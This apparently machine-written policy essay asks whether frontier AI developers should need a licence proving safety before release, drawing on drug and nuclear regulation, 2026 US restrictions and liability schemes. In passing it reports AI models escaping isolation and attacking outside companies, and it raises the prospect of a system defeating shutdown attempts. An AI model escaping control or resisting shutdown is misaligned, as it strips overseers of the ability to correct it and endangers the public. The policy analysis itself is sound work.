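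People who work on AI give alarming estimates of the danger. Hinton has put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10 per cent. Russell says in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) that engineers at leading companies have told him 60 or 70 per cent. At the same summit, Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne called the risks serious but did not expect "doom and gloom" within five years.

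Russell compares such estimates with a limit of 1 in 10 million a year that he says European nuclear plants must meet, and concludes that AI is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". His arithmetic overstates the gap. Dividing 10 per cent by 1 in 10 million gives 1 million, and 60 per cent gives 6 million. He also compares a risk spread over decades with an annual limit. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35 per cent a year, or 35,000 times the limit. The gap is still huge if the 10 per cent estimate is meaningful.

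Hinton acknowledges that his figure is a personal estimate, not the result of a detailed statistical analysis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to basing policy on such numbers at all. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes their view that insurers can calculate premiums from records of past claims, but estimates of AI risk have no comparable foundation.

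Other critics distrust the people making the estimates. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Russell replies that Sam Altman was warning of extinction before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to promote, the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to take control. This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch, but sincere estimates can still be badly wrong.

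The argument needs only the claim that AI *may* cause grave harm. With a world population of 8 billion, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths. But almost any activity would look intolerable if critics could multiply a made-up probability by the world's population, so the claim needs some evidence that the harm could happen.

There is now some evidence that developers could lose control of AI. Models have escaped their isolation and attacked outside companies, though without doing catastrophic damage. For misuse, Russell's testimony cites researchers who used a drug-discovery program to look for poisons and got 40,000 candidates in under six hours. A list of molecules is not a weapon, however, and most of the beginners in Hong's laboratory trial failed even with AI's help. The evidence is strong enough to take the danger seriously, but not to say how strict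 the standard of proof should be.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor think of AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, but they do not mean that it will have little effect. They object that both hopeful and fearful predictions treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In a slide presentation called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades and says of preparations for catastrophic risk, "We have work to do but we’re on track."

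If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, people will have time to notice problems and correct them. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, therefore recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. A hospital that can run for weeks without the electricity grid is better protected against both an AI-assisted cyberattack and a storm. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

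*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a government puts all its effort into controlling developers, one stolen or foreign model could defeat the policy. A ban could also deny defenders the models they would use to find and fix weak software.

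AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of the assumptions behind this, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe through outside controls even if it does not share their aims. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, treats biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI could do in forecasting and persuasion are already out of date.

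Resilience works only if a country can recover from the harm and learn from its mistakes. It can do so after an attack on its power grid, but it might not recover from a sufficiently deadly pandemic, or from an AI system that kept defeating attempts to shut it down. Governments can also require both resilience and proof of safety before release, just as reactor owners need evacuation plans as well as a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that controlling developers should not be the only defence, but this does not mean that governments should not control them.

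Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments will follow their recommendations. Resilience requires better ordinary policymaking, they write, and officials find it easier to justify restricting AI companies than intervening in society at large. If governments do not invest in resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will be forced into extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective".

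### What the laws on medicines and reactors support

Neither drug law nor nuclear law requires perfect safety. In his testimony, Russell speaks of ensuring "with absolute certainty" that very capable AI remains safe, a standard no drug or reactor has met. The comparison supports asking AI developers to show that a model is safe enough, but someone would still have to decide what level of safety is enough.

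Russell also overstates how widely the law applies this burden of proof. A shop can sell a new sandwich without official approval. Food businesses mostly follow general rules and hazard plans, which inspectors check. The comparison with medicines and reactors works only if AI shares the features that led lawmakers to treat them as exceptions.

The existence of a law also does not show that the law is good. Peltzman and other critics think the burden of proof has kept useful drugs from patients, and critics of nuclear regulation think it has kept coal plants open. Someone who fully accepted those criticisms would see the two laws as a warning against requiring AI developers to prove safety first.

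Lawmakers gave the FDA its main powers in 1938 and 1962, after medicines had killed or injured large numbers of people. They passed the law on civilian reactors before any major accident at a commercial plant, but only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Hatz reports that several researchers see this as an important difference from AI, because nothing has yet produced a similar consensus about it.

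Russell recounts a conversation with an unnamed AI chief executive who expects governments to act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" (Gilman, *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*). The executive considers this the best case, because the alternative is a larger, irreversible disaster. Russell's example of a Chernobyl-scale disaster is a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or financial system for weeks, killing people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. He estimates that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars in today's money, compared with 20 million deaths and $16 trillion for COVID-19.

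Learning from disasters worked tolerably well for medicines because society could still pass better laws after even the worst drug disasters. The same approach would fail for a disaster that people could not recover from. That is a good reason to act earlier with AI, but politicians would have to impose large costs before they had the kind of evidence that persuaded their predecessors.

Hinton says that technology companies want to treat AI as governments treated thalidomide, releasing it first and dealing with lawsuits afterwards. In the United States, the company seeking to sell thalidomide had to convince Frances Kelsey at the FDA that it was safe, so she could keep it off the market without knowing what was wrong with it. Requiring AI developers to prove safety could likewise protect people from a danger that nobody has identified.

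### A product that no test could clear

Kelsey could ask the company for better studies, which it could in principle have done. The case is harder when a product is useful but no possible study would be good enough.

Suppose a company breeds a soil bacterium that improves harvests and would save a million people a year from starvation. Once released, it would spread around the world and nobody could remove it. Some biologists fear that it could later evolve to destroy staple crops, causing a famine that would kill 4 billion people. No greenhouse trial could reproduce decades of evolution in every soil on Earth, and nobody understands the process well enough to calculate the risk. A law requiring the company to prove the bacterium safe would therefore in effect ban it.

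Over 50 years the bacterium would save 50 million lives. If *p* is the chance of the famine, the expected number of deaths from it is 4 billion × *p*, so the gains and losses are equal when

*p* = 50 million / 4 billion = 1.25 per cent, or 1 in 80

Nobody can find out whether the true chance of the famine is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20. At 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 400,000 deaths, and the ban causes many more deaths than it prevents. At 1 in 20, the expected toll is 200 million, and the ban is right.

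Supporters of the ban can argue that the government could lift it if somebody invented a good test, but nobody could recall the bacterium once it was released. The 4 billion people at risk have not agreed to the release. And if the law excused products that were too hard to test, companies would have a reason to make their products hard to test.

Opponents can reply that people will certainly die of hunger because of the ban, while the famine may never happen. A standard that no product could meet would reject a harmless bacterium and a deadly one alike. It would also not encourage research, because no result would satisfy the regulator. Critics can imagine an unlikely disaster from almost any major invention, so a government that applied the rule consistently might never allow such inventions.

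The ban seems right in this case, provided that the biologists have specific evidence for their fear, mainly because of the scale and permanence of the harm. The difficulty of proving safety would not be enough by itself. The FDA has proposed making allowances for such difficulty, as with gene-editing treatments designed for a single child. But that child would probably get worse without treatment, the parents can consent, and a mistake would harm only the patient. The claim that difficulty never excuses a developer is too broad, but these reasons for an exception do not apply to a worldwide catastrophe.

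Unlike proof that the bacterium is safe, proof that AI is safe may be impossible only for now. Russell expects people eventually to develop provably safe AI, and he thinks safety requirements would make developers do more of the research. Lack of money should not stop them. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Anthropic has committed $1 trillion to infrastructure, a thousand times what Hinton says it takes to get a drug approved. But developers still need a method for proving safety. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) says, "We have no technical mechanisms to verify the integrity of an AI system." A ban that lasts until somebody finds such a method could last two years or fifty.

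Some people would accept an open-ended ban on the most advanced systems. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British defence secretary calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An explicit ban is more honest than one imposed through a test that nobody can pass, because a legislature would vote on the ban itself.

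### How AI differs from a drug or a reactor

A general-purpose model has far more uses than a drug or a reactor, and no set of tests could cover them all. Russell therefore proposes testing for a short list of unacceptable behaviours, which is a much smaller task. He would take a system off the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers or gave guidance on making biological weapons. But he concedes that a system could meet all his requirements and still be dangerous, and that in 2023 nobody knew how to write a rule that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival.

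Much of the harm from AI depends on what users do with it. Critics ask why AI companies should answer for criminals when knife makers do not have to prove that no customer will stab anyone. This objection matters because Hinton himself has said that misuse accounts for most of the risk, and all of it in the short term. But governments do restrict explosives, deadly viruses and nuclear material, because one criminal could kill many people with them. Reactor owners must also guard their fuel against theft. A model that could help thousands of users at once do similar harm is more like explosives than like a knife.

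A more serious difference is that AI software can be copied. Nobody can recall the copies, which strengthens the moral case for proof before release, but copying also makes the rule harder to enforce. Russell considers it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. He suggests making chips check for an approved signature or a proof of safety before they run a program. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, which helps, but he admits that the change would be a huge undertaking.

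Developers also replace their models so quickly that a ten-month review might finish after the model was obsolete. They can move that fast partly because they do not need permission, so their speed is a weak argument against requiring it. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes OpenAI's former safety lead asking for "careful, time-consuming planning" before releases. Hinton guesses that things may get much worse within a year or two, because AI is starting to help build better AI. The pace is a bigger problem for regulators, who might have to learn much faster than the FDA did in the more than half a century between its first drug law and the 1962 amendments.

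Another objection is that if the United States required proof and China did not, the world might face the same danger from a Chinese model. Schneier on Security assumes that competing frontier models are a few months behind the leader and open-source ones less than a year behind, so a ban on one company would gain little time. Hinton is not convinced that companies should continue because China might get there first. Russell argues that losing control of AI would hurt every country, and points to the international ban on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. That agreement was easier to reach because scientists had measured the damage and manufacturers could develop substitutes. His argument also applies better to loss of control, which nobody wants, than to AI that one government hopes to use as a weapon against another.

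Finally, the benefits of AI could be much larger than those of any drug. Russell's testimony values a tenfold rise in world output at about $14 quadrillion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, delaying that gain by one year would cost $700 trillion, several times annual world output. But an early catastrophe would destroy the whole gain, so on these figures a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 5 percentage points. The threshold is lower if the lives and wealth that already exist are counted too. The $700 trillion estimate is also too high, because it is based on the full benefits arriving as soon as companies release the technology. However, a year's delay would be mostly a loss if nobody learned anything about safety during it.

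The objections about copying and foreign rivals are the hardest to answer, because one country could sacrifice a great deal by making developers prove safety and still not be safe. That does not mean developers deserve to be excused from the burden.

### What an analogy can support

In the 43 works Hatz reviewed, researchers often compared AI to nuclear technology in ways that did not depend on a close resemblance. She therefore disagrees with the many critics who think the two are too different for one to teach anything about the other.

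Some researchers borrowed concepts, for example by adapting the theory of nuclear deterrence to ask whether rival countries might threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They also looked for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study in the review concludes that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead would seem just as unfair to its rivals. Other researchers used nuclear history to show that governments had once seriously considered ideas that now sound extreme, such as giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous work.

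A comparison can be useful even when it fails. Many of the works examine proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They often conclude that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and some suggest tracking the supply of advanced chips instead.

This defence of analogy does not cover the argument for proof before release, because that argument applies a rule for reactors directly to AI, and Hatz accepts that direct transfers need close similarity. Supporters can take the idea for the rule from nuclear regulation and learn from nuclear history how it might go wrong, but they have to justify it from facts about AI: the harm could be irreversible, most of the potential victims have not consented, and the developer knows more about the model than anyone else. These facts could be persuasive without any comparison to drugs or reactors.

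Hatz also passes on some cautions about learning from history. The nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can test how different rules would have changed it.

### Stronger and weaker conclusions

The argument's conclusion is that nobody may build or release a frontier model without showing it to be safe enough. Russell's and Hinton's concerns could also support less demanding conclusions.

| Conclusion | What the developer must do | What has to be true |
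|---|---|---|
| No release without proof | Show that every frontier model is safe enough before releasing it, and perhaps before building it | All four premises, and the danger avoided must outweigh the benefits lost |
| Proof in proportion to danger | Provide stronger evidence for models that could do more harm | Grave harm is possible, difficulty does not excuse the most dangerous models, and somebody can tell which those are |
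| A duty to produce evidence | Run serious tests, let outsiders check them and report the results | Grave harm is possible, and the developer is best placed to investigate it |

The duty to produce evidence hardly depends on the comparison with medicines and reactors. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. But it does not settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If nobody can block the release, the company can publish its doubts and release the model anyway, which leaves the burden of proof with the public.

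Requiring proof in proportion to danger avoids holding a harmless model to the standard for a dangerous one. Libnanews' *AI* notes that a mistake in a draft matters much less than a mistaken action in a working system, and that a model which only writes text can do less than an agent. But ranking the models is difficult, as Russell admitted that nobody could define the dangerous class. A regulator could address this by requiring the developer to show that its model is too weak to belong in a higher class.

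For the most powerful models, requiring proof in proportion to danger gives the same result as the strong conclusion. If a developer can show neither that its model is incapable of irreversible harm nor that its safeguards would prevent such harm, a regulator applying either rule would have to refuse approval. The two rules differ mainly over ordinary models, where the strong conclusion would give up large benefits to prevent harms that society could probably correct.

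## What licensing frontier AI would mean and how far governments have gone

A regulator can refuse approval only if a company legally needs it. A licence is legal permission that a company must have to carry on an activity, and the government can withdraw it. Most existing AI laws, and many proposals that people call licensing, do not require a licence in this sense.

### Licences and weaker rules

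The United States and the European Union both set detailed safety standards for cars. Under the American system of self-certified conformity, a manufacturer certifies that its own cars comply and starts selling them. The government tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall. The European system works like a licence, because a national authority has to approve each new type of car before it can be sold.

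Registration requires less of a company than licensing does. The company tells the government who it is and what it is doing, so officials know whom to inspect, but they cannot reject it. Disclosure rules require a company to publish information. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to explain how its safety practices match new legal requirements in California and the EU.

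An audit is stricter because an outsider checks the company's claims, but its effect depends on who has to act if the auditor finds problems.

Under all these weaker rules, a developer can sell a model with poor evidence of its safety unless someone intervenes. The burden of proof is therefore on the regulator, however much paperwork the developer has to produce.

### What the licence would cover

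A government could license the company, each training run, each release or the data centre.

| What needs a licence | What the licence can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Weak security, poor management, careless use of models inside the company | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| The training run | Plans for a risky model, before anyone can steal it or it can escape | Abilities that nobody predicted, and models trained with less computing power |
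| The release | Dangers that show up in tests of the finished model | Harm during training, testing or internal use |
| The data centre | Secret training runs | Whether a declared training run is safe |

A licensed company would not need new permission for every model, which suits an industry that replaces its products every few months. Banks are licensed this way, and the regulator can attach conditions to the licence or withdraw it. But the regulator would mostly see evidence of how the company manages risk, and a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

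A licence for release would let the regulator judge a finished model, but it would not cover accidents during testing or training, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the September escape at OpenAI.

Licensing the training run covers those cases, but the regulator has to decide before the model exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that governments often don't learn what a model can do until its developer has trained or even released it. Regulators therefore use the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in for capability. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations (100 trillion trillion).

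The amount of computing used in training becomes a worse stand-in for ability as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing, and would need no licence. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems. That limits the burden of licensing, but it exempts older kinds of dangerous model just as more companies can afford to build them.

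Data centres are easier to find than software. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each item on the main nuclear export control list has 6 to 59. A government could use its control of data centres to enforce the other kinds of licence, but it would still need a way to judge the models.

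### Four proposed schemes

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) would require developers of the largest AI projects to get approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. The regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador admits that somebody must still specify what makes a model ready for release and find reliable ways to test it. He also worries about developers who deploy without permission, and about the cost of reviewing models that turn out to be harmless.

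Licensing the training of a model is easier today than licensing its release. A regulator can check the developer's security, isolation and plans for stopping before training starts, but to approve a release it needs evidence about how the model will behave, which nobody can yet supply to the standard of a drug trial or a reactor analysis.

Belfield would reach a similar system gradually. His scheme has four parts, and each turns a duty to report into a form of control:

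- Developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a safety case for each, and may eventually need approval to begin.
- They describe their security, and later have to meet fixed standards. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company was likely to stop a cybercrime gang, let alone a hostile state.
- They report large data centres, then let auditors see how the chips are being used, and later admit inspectors.
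- They share their own safety tests, then accept independent ones, and finally wait for a regulator to authorize the release of high-risk models.

Companies that refused would lose access to advanced chips. An auditor could monitor chips without reading anyone's data by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen ones. A chip that responds too slowly may be in use for an undeclared training run. This scheme gives regulators time to learn, but the public bears the burden of proof until the later steps take effect.

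In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the American securities industry and oversees stockbrokers under a government agency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The scheme could become a licence only at that second stage, and only if models had to pass the tests as well as take them.

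The article, written in part by former AI advisers at two federal agencies, compares an evaluator funded by companies to the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. It therefore proposes using only money from outside the industry to write the definition of "safe", and spending the industry's money on shared testing equipment. That protects the standard, but a body that depends on companies for access to their models would still be weak.

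*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal, borrows more directly from nuclear regulation. It would have government scientists and security agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It cites the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities as a model. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies with full access to their models.

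The Energy Department can sort its facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far it could spread. An AI hazard level would depend on abilities that are much harder to measure, so six months looks optimistic. The proposal also does not explicitly give the examiners the power to stop a model's release, so if they found a serious danger, they could still have to rely on the company to act or on some other law.

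### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for certain frontier models. Developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. Under the order's terms, the scheme did not authorize mandatory licensing or advance clearance.

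Within weeks the government had restricted some of the most capable models anyway. Two members of Congress said in a statement that the Commerce Department had used export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the government caused two leading American models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month. OpenAI then appeared to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

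Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called this a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argued that nobody, including the officials deciding, knew how to qualify for a licence. He predicted that officials would refuse every request for general release until they had a safety standard. The piece carries a note that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

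Ball was right about the two Anthropic models. The government used legal powers to take them off the market, and Anthropic could not restore access on its own. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear because the government made a request, not a legal order. But OpenAI had just seen the government take its main rival's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order.

His prediction was too pessimistic. The shutdown ended after 18 days, and OpenAI released a more capable model, Astra, in September. Ball's complaint about secrecy has proved more accurate. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House eventually showed an outline of its review framework to a handful of technology companies but did not publish it. Civil society groups wrote to ask for it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued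 to obtain it.

In June 2026 AI developers had to prove their models were safe without knowing how much proof would be enough. Some secrecy is justified, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish what it tests for, what result is good enough, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has never put a number on "adequate protection" either, but an applicant can read its detailed rules and challenge its decision in court.

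Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety law, because governments designed them to decide which foreigners may receive a technology. The controls include no method for deciding whether a product is safe enough for anyone to use.

### The law in December 2026

Of all Western laws, the EU AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers over frontier models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission, test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale or order a recall. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

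China comes closer to requiring permission. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the government before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. Officials focus on political content, so approval is weak evidence that a model could not help someone build a weapon or escape human control.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models at release, and tell the state about critical incidents, usually within 15 days. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere. Another California bill, SB 813, proposed that private bodies certify developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits.

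New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires safety frameworks, registration with a new state office and incident reports within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with the developer making the first judgment of that risk, but the final law dropped the ban.

Congress has passed nothing comparable, though its members have introduced many bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, the government would license the independent organisations that assess AI companies but not the companies themselves, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's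 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary would have to find the danger first, so the burden of proof would stay with the government.

Two newer proposals are stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system, in which an advanced model needs approval before release. It says the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three House members, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

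The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release and after substantial changes. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, normally 30 days with a possible 30-day extension. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, which Congress removed in 1962. The deadline would protect companies from endless delay, but it would also let them release a model because reviewers had run out of time.

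An older bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would require developers to submit models above the 10²⁶ threshold to the Energy Department for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a developer could not deploy a model without taking part. Compulsory testing gives the public better information, but it becomes approval regulation, such as licensing, only if the government can refuse a model that does badly.

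| Rule or proposal | Status | Must the developer get permission before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | Not officially, though the government has blocked models |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Perhaps, once testing becomes compulsory |
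| Framework with AI hazard levels | Proposal | It does not say |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No, but the government could suspend a model |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Yes, unless the review misses its deadline |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes |

None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that members of Congress still disagree about the main ideas, including whether a federal law should override state ones. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If everyone voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join every Democrat.

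Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Trump has said the government already has the powers it needs. The June restrictions suggest he is partly right about the power to stop a model, but those powers came without a published safety test.

### Objections to a licensing body

A licensing agency for frontier AI could concentrate on severe misuse and loss of control, and leave medical advice to medical regulators. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors without regulating what people do with the electricity. Licensing every use of AI would be harder to justify, because people use general-purpose models to write contracts, diagnose illnesses and teach children, and no single agency could understand all of these activities.

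Critics also fear that licensing would protect the industry's leading companies. A $20 million review would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion project but double the cost of a $20 million one. Most proposals therefore exempt smaller developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies keep a way to shut down their systems, applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems trained with more than $100 million of computing. An exemption based on money has the same weakness as one based on computing, because a cheap model may later become dangerous.

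A regulator may also become too close to the companies it regulates. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. An independent agency would be safer, although a president can pressure it too.

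The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. Officials who control access to the most capable models could reward allies, punish critics or keep the best models for the government. Ball thinks bad outcomes become more likely if only a few already powerful groups have access. The June restrictions show how quickly a government can limit access. Written criteria, reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, but judges would find it hard to overrule the government on classified and highly technical evidence.

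Delay also costs developers money. Ball says they recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of it. The loss is smaller if every competitor has to wait equally long, or if reviewers start work before training ends. Ball also argues that companies learn to make safeguards work by watching many people use them. He is right about ordinary faults, which a staged release can reveal, but an irreversible harm has to be prevented from happening even once.

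In the United States, licensing could also conflict with the right to free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government's licensing of encryption software violated that right. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges settled the question. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) matters more for the burden of proof. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act quickly, go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film. If judges treated a model like a film, the government would have to prove it dangerous.

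Supporters of licensing can reply that the government may regulate what software does, even if people also use code to express ideas. Software that controls a nuclear reactor, for example, has to meet safety rules. This reply is strongest when the rule restricts running an agent that can attack computers, and weakest when it restricts a researcher from publishing a model's parameters for others to study. How the courts would treat a frontier model is uncertain.

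The shortage of expertise may be the most urgent practical problem. Ball reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre hired a leader with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom senior officials fired within days. Much of the centre's staff was reportedly under a stop-work order during the crisis over Anthropic's models. Congress could let the agency charge fees and pay higher salaries, as it does for some financial regulators. This would attract more testers, but they would still need a test that nobody has invented.

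In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that it would take years to develop methods for measuring loss of control and to certify assessors to apply them. If Congress cancelled state laws immediately, there could be a period with no working rules. The three main bills in December avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place.

### Liability and insurance as an alternative

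A government could avoid many of these problems by making developers pay for the harm they cause and requiring them to insure against it. Officials would not have to decide which models are safe. Insurers would charge more for a risky model, so a developer could save money by making its model safer.

Nuclear power provides a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would decide how to pay for any damage beyond it. Because every owner pays for a serious accident at any of these reactors, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

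Cristian Trout proposed adapting nuclear liability rules to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). A developer would be liable for certain severe accidents even if nobody could prove it had been careless, and other companies in the supply chain would not share the liability. The developer would have to carry insurance up to a limit. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and demand precautions, as nuclear insurers do with power plants.

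This could work well for harms that an insurer can afford to cover. Hacking incidents, for example, are frequent enough to produce a record of claims, and insurers can usually put a price on the damage. It would also give developers an incentive to prevent harms that regulators had not thought of.

A shared liability pool for AI developers would not cover the largest disasters. The Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at nearly $190 billion, about twelve times the American nuclear pool. COVID-19 cost $16 trillion, according to the figure Russell uses. If five AI developers each promised $20 billion, their pool would cover 0.6 per cent of that. A developer that can lose only $20 billion will discount any harm beyond that amount, as the billion-dollar firm did in the earlier liability example. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to order or receive payment.

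Trout addresses part of this in a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He proposes that the government cover losses beyond what private insurers can bear and charge developers a fee based on the risk, so that they pay before a disaster, while they still have the money. Officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts and would spend the fees on safety research.

The fee would be hard to set. For a possible loss of $16 trillion, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 implies a fee of $1.6 billion, while a risk of 1 in 100 implies $160 billion. Expert estimates of AI risk differ at least that widely. Large developers could pay the lower fee, but the higher one would stop most of them from operating. Officials setting the fee would have to make much the same judgement as a licensing agency, with the same poor evidence.

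The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested another remedy in 2024. When an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that did not happen. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify. Weil's rule can apply only after a near miss, and it depends on a jury being able to estimate how close the near miss came to a catastrophe.

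Liability and insurance are therefore better as additions to a licence than as replacements for one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor owners to carry insurance as well as show that their plants are safe.

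## Whether developers will stop or accept a licence of their own accord

No American law requires a licence for frontier AI, so a developer that cannot show its model is safe usually decides for itself whether to stop. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work for weeks at a time, and both asked for binding rules.

### Four ways of stopping

Pausing training is often the cheapest way for a developer to stop, because customers keep paying for the models already on sale and the developer can restart when it likes.

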